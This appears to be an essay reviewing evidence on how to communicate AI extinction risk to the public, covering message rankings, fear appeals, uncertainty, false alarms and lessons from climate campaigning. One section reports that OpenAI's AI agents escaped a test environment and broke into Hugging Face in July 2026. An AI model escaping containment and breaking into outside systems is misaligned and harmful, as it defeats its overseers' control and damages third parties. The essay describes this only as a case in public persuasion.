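*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages on six themes would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and extinction last. The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They name no separate commissioner, so the organisations that might use the advice also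 produced it.

Their method is good at ranking messages but can't show how persuasive any of them is. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them would persuade people. In a pilot study, Wilson found that 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Messages about extinction could therefore be persuasive and still rank below messages about jobs.

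Choosing a message also doesn't show that someone would act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in their focus groups cared about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and thought retraining was their own responsibility. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, those who read that AI would replace jobs were less willing to engage politically with AI's future than those who read that it would create them. This may be because the good news made people more willing, not because the bad news made them less so. Even so, campaigners can't assume that the most popular theme will get people to protest.

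The most direct comparison of fear and hope comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, which Johanna Roniger summarises in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read no article.

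All three articles increased support for regulation, with no significant difference between them, although an automated summary on the same forum lists hope as the most effective approach. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which is consistent with Witte's model. Both the hopeful and the frightening article slightly increased people's intention to read or talk more about the risk. Roniger asks readers to treat the results cautiously, because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

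A talk can also change minds, at least among people who choose to attend. In March 2026, Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

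The jump in the median overstates the change in opinion, because 61% of the 89 people didn't change their answer. People chose from ranges such as 40 to 60%, so the median could only move in large jumps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only half of those present completed both questionnaires, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the paper. Newcomers changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

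Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people felt hopeless. But the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, which would be odd if the talk had convinced them that nothing could help. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring hopelessness. Readers of a "Doomsday" text became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Losing confidence in safety tests could equally lead someone to despair or to demand better tests. No experiment seems to have measured hopelessness about AI directly, so Mann's claim remains untested for AI.

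### Uncertainty, false alarms and trust

Giving a range around a figure in a news report lowered people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly, although campaigners sometimes fear that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website. Vague verbal warnings that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more.

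Giving a range of possible outcomes can increase trust. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans a prediction of sea level rise. Adding a best and a worst case made people trust the scientists more, but the benefit disappeared when participants also read that storm surges made the full consequences impossible to predict. People seem comfortable with uncertainty that has limits. This finding is hard to apply to warnings about AI, because expert estimates vary so widely that a narrow range would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

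False alarms also reduce trust. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also told the probability of frost. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a history of false alarms.

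Even a perfect forecaster would produce many false alarms when a disaster is much more costly than preparing for it. Preparing is worthwhile if:

**probability of disaster > cost of preparing ÷ loss prevented**

Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million in losses if a flood came. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. Officials who evacuate at a 6% chance are right to do so, but about 94 times in 100 no flood will come. People will soon stop listening if officials announce each time that a flood is coming. If they instead announce a 6% chance, they will have told the truth every time, although some residents will still complain.

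The same reasoning favours stating a probability for AI catastrophe. But residents can compare flood forecasts with what happened on hundreds of nights. Extinction warnings have no such record, so people who issue them have to earn trust by making shorter-term forecasts and admitting when those were wrong.

### How good is the usual advice?

Campaigners and researchers have drawn lessons from the climate movement's mistakes. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner for people in AI safety, collects several, some much better supported by evidence than others.

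The best-supported advice is to pair warnings of danger with something people can do. Both reviews of fear appeals favour this, as does Goldwert's experiment. The action has to be one that could plausibly help. Mann favours small first steps, such as changing light bulbs, because they may lead to larger ones, but he admits that people who feel they have done their part may then oppose a carbon tax. Vlasceanu's data slightly ease that concern, since people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees. For AI, campaigners can ask people to call their representative about a particular bill, since the public can't be asked to align a superintelligence.

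It also makes sense to state a forecast's conditions, though the case for doing so rests more on logic than on experiments. A condition such as "if we build it with present methods" identifies what would have to change, and the forecast doesn't fail if people change it. But listeners often miss the condition, as many did with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it probably has to be in the headline as well as the explanation.

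UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which 2,440 American adults read different predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but barely changed their support for measures such as retraining. A near date therefore creates little of the urgency its advocates hope for, at least about jobs, and once it passes it gives critics an easy target, as the climate movement learned. *Notes* makes a similar complaint about treating 1.5 degrees as a cliff edge. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 shouldn't hide it, but can give a range of dates and say how likely each is.

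Some climate campaigners long resisted talk of adaptation because they thought it sounded like surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. The fear seems exaggerated, since in 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues found little sign that learning about adaptation reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. *Notes* recommends adaptation for AI too, citing researchers who argue that preventing dangerous systems becomes harder as more developers can build them. Adaptation could help with cyberattacks or lost jobs. It would do much less against a superintelligence that had already escaped control, so in that case it can only supplement prevention.

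Evidence from the climate debate gives fairly good support to the advice to stay out of party politics. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in 2021 that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change after news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians. AI campaigners still have a chance to avoid this. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, write that AI has not become strongly polarising. But neutrality has a disadvantage, because parties supply voters, money and legislators. If only one party is willing to introduce a bill, campaigners may have to choose between working with that party and having no bill.

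### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Some campaigners expect a disaster to persuade people for them. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For people who had warned about loss of control, this incident came closest yet to demonstrating it.

Engagious, an American research firm, was testing messages at the time. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In late July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in, which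 had a large effect on both liberals and conservatives.

This is encouraging for campaigners, but it is weak evidence because the groups were small by design and the researchers also changed other parts of the script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and they openly admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that associations with Hollywood make the risk seem unreal. Engagious's participants did mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but many were still horrified.

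Most of them had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, weeks after it happened. A crisis can make a warning believable, but somebody has to tell people about it. *Notes* describes how the news faded after critics pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for the test. It cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. His theory would explain why floods and heatwaves have done so little for climate policy, though it is easier to apply to past events than to test.

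Conservatives in the Engagious sessions distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more open to specific rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents and to have a way to shut AI off in a crisis. In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

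### When the speaker thinks the odds are poor

People who expect to avert a catastrophe can easily say both that the danger is urgent and that action can help. This is harder for someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity will probably fail. Some listeners may give up if he tells them his real estimate, but he would be deceiving them if he gave a more cheerful one.

A speaker can partly resolve the conflict by separating the odds of success from the difference an action would make. Suppose a treaty campaign would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The outlook is still bleak, but the campaign adds as much as one that raised the chance from 80% to 85%. A speaker can honestly say both that the odds are poor and that the campaign is worth joining. But listeners may hear "this will probably fail" as "this doesn't work", the belief that Witte's model associates with avoidance.

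Optimism can also make people trust a speaker less. Mann said in 2024 that it was not too late to keep warming below 1.5 degrees, and that the obstacles were "entirely political". Hansen had said a few months earlier that the target was dead. Mann and Hotez accuse Hansen of confusing the physics with pessimism about politics, which is a fair criticism. But politics can also put the target out of reach, and Hansen's forecast now looks much better. Mann could have avoided the problem by saying that the target was physically possible but governments would probably miss it.

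Listeners also need honest odds for decisions unrelated to the campaign. Someone deciding whether to have a child or pay into a pension would want to know whether a speaker privately thinks the danger is 5% or 50%. Governments need the same information, and Davidson and Kemp argue that democracies depend on open assessment of risks, whatever the effect on morale. They also warn of a "stomp reflex", in which leaders use talk of catastrophe to justify emergency powers. A candid speaker therefore has reason to oppose such powers as well as describe the danger.

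Campaigners don't have to open every speech with a probability of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with concerns about jobs and children, then using public pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They concede that the effort might get no further than parental controls for chatbots. The plan is honest if campaigners care about those everyday harms and say openly what else the rules are for. If they mention children only to recruit people for a different cause, supporters who find out will have good reason to feel used.

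Staying honest without causing fatalism is hardest for someone who believes that nothing people can do will affect whether catastrophe comes. They can't truthfully recommend a petition as a way to prevent it. They can still suggest ways to limit the harm if they expect a collapse, but if they expect extinction, they have little to offer except comfort, and they should be very sure of their evidence before telling others to stop trying.
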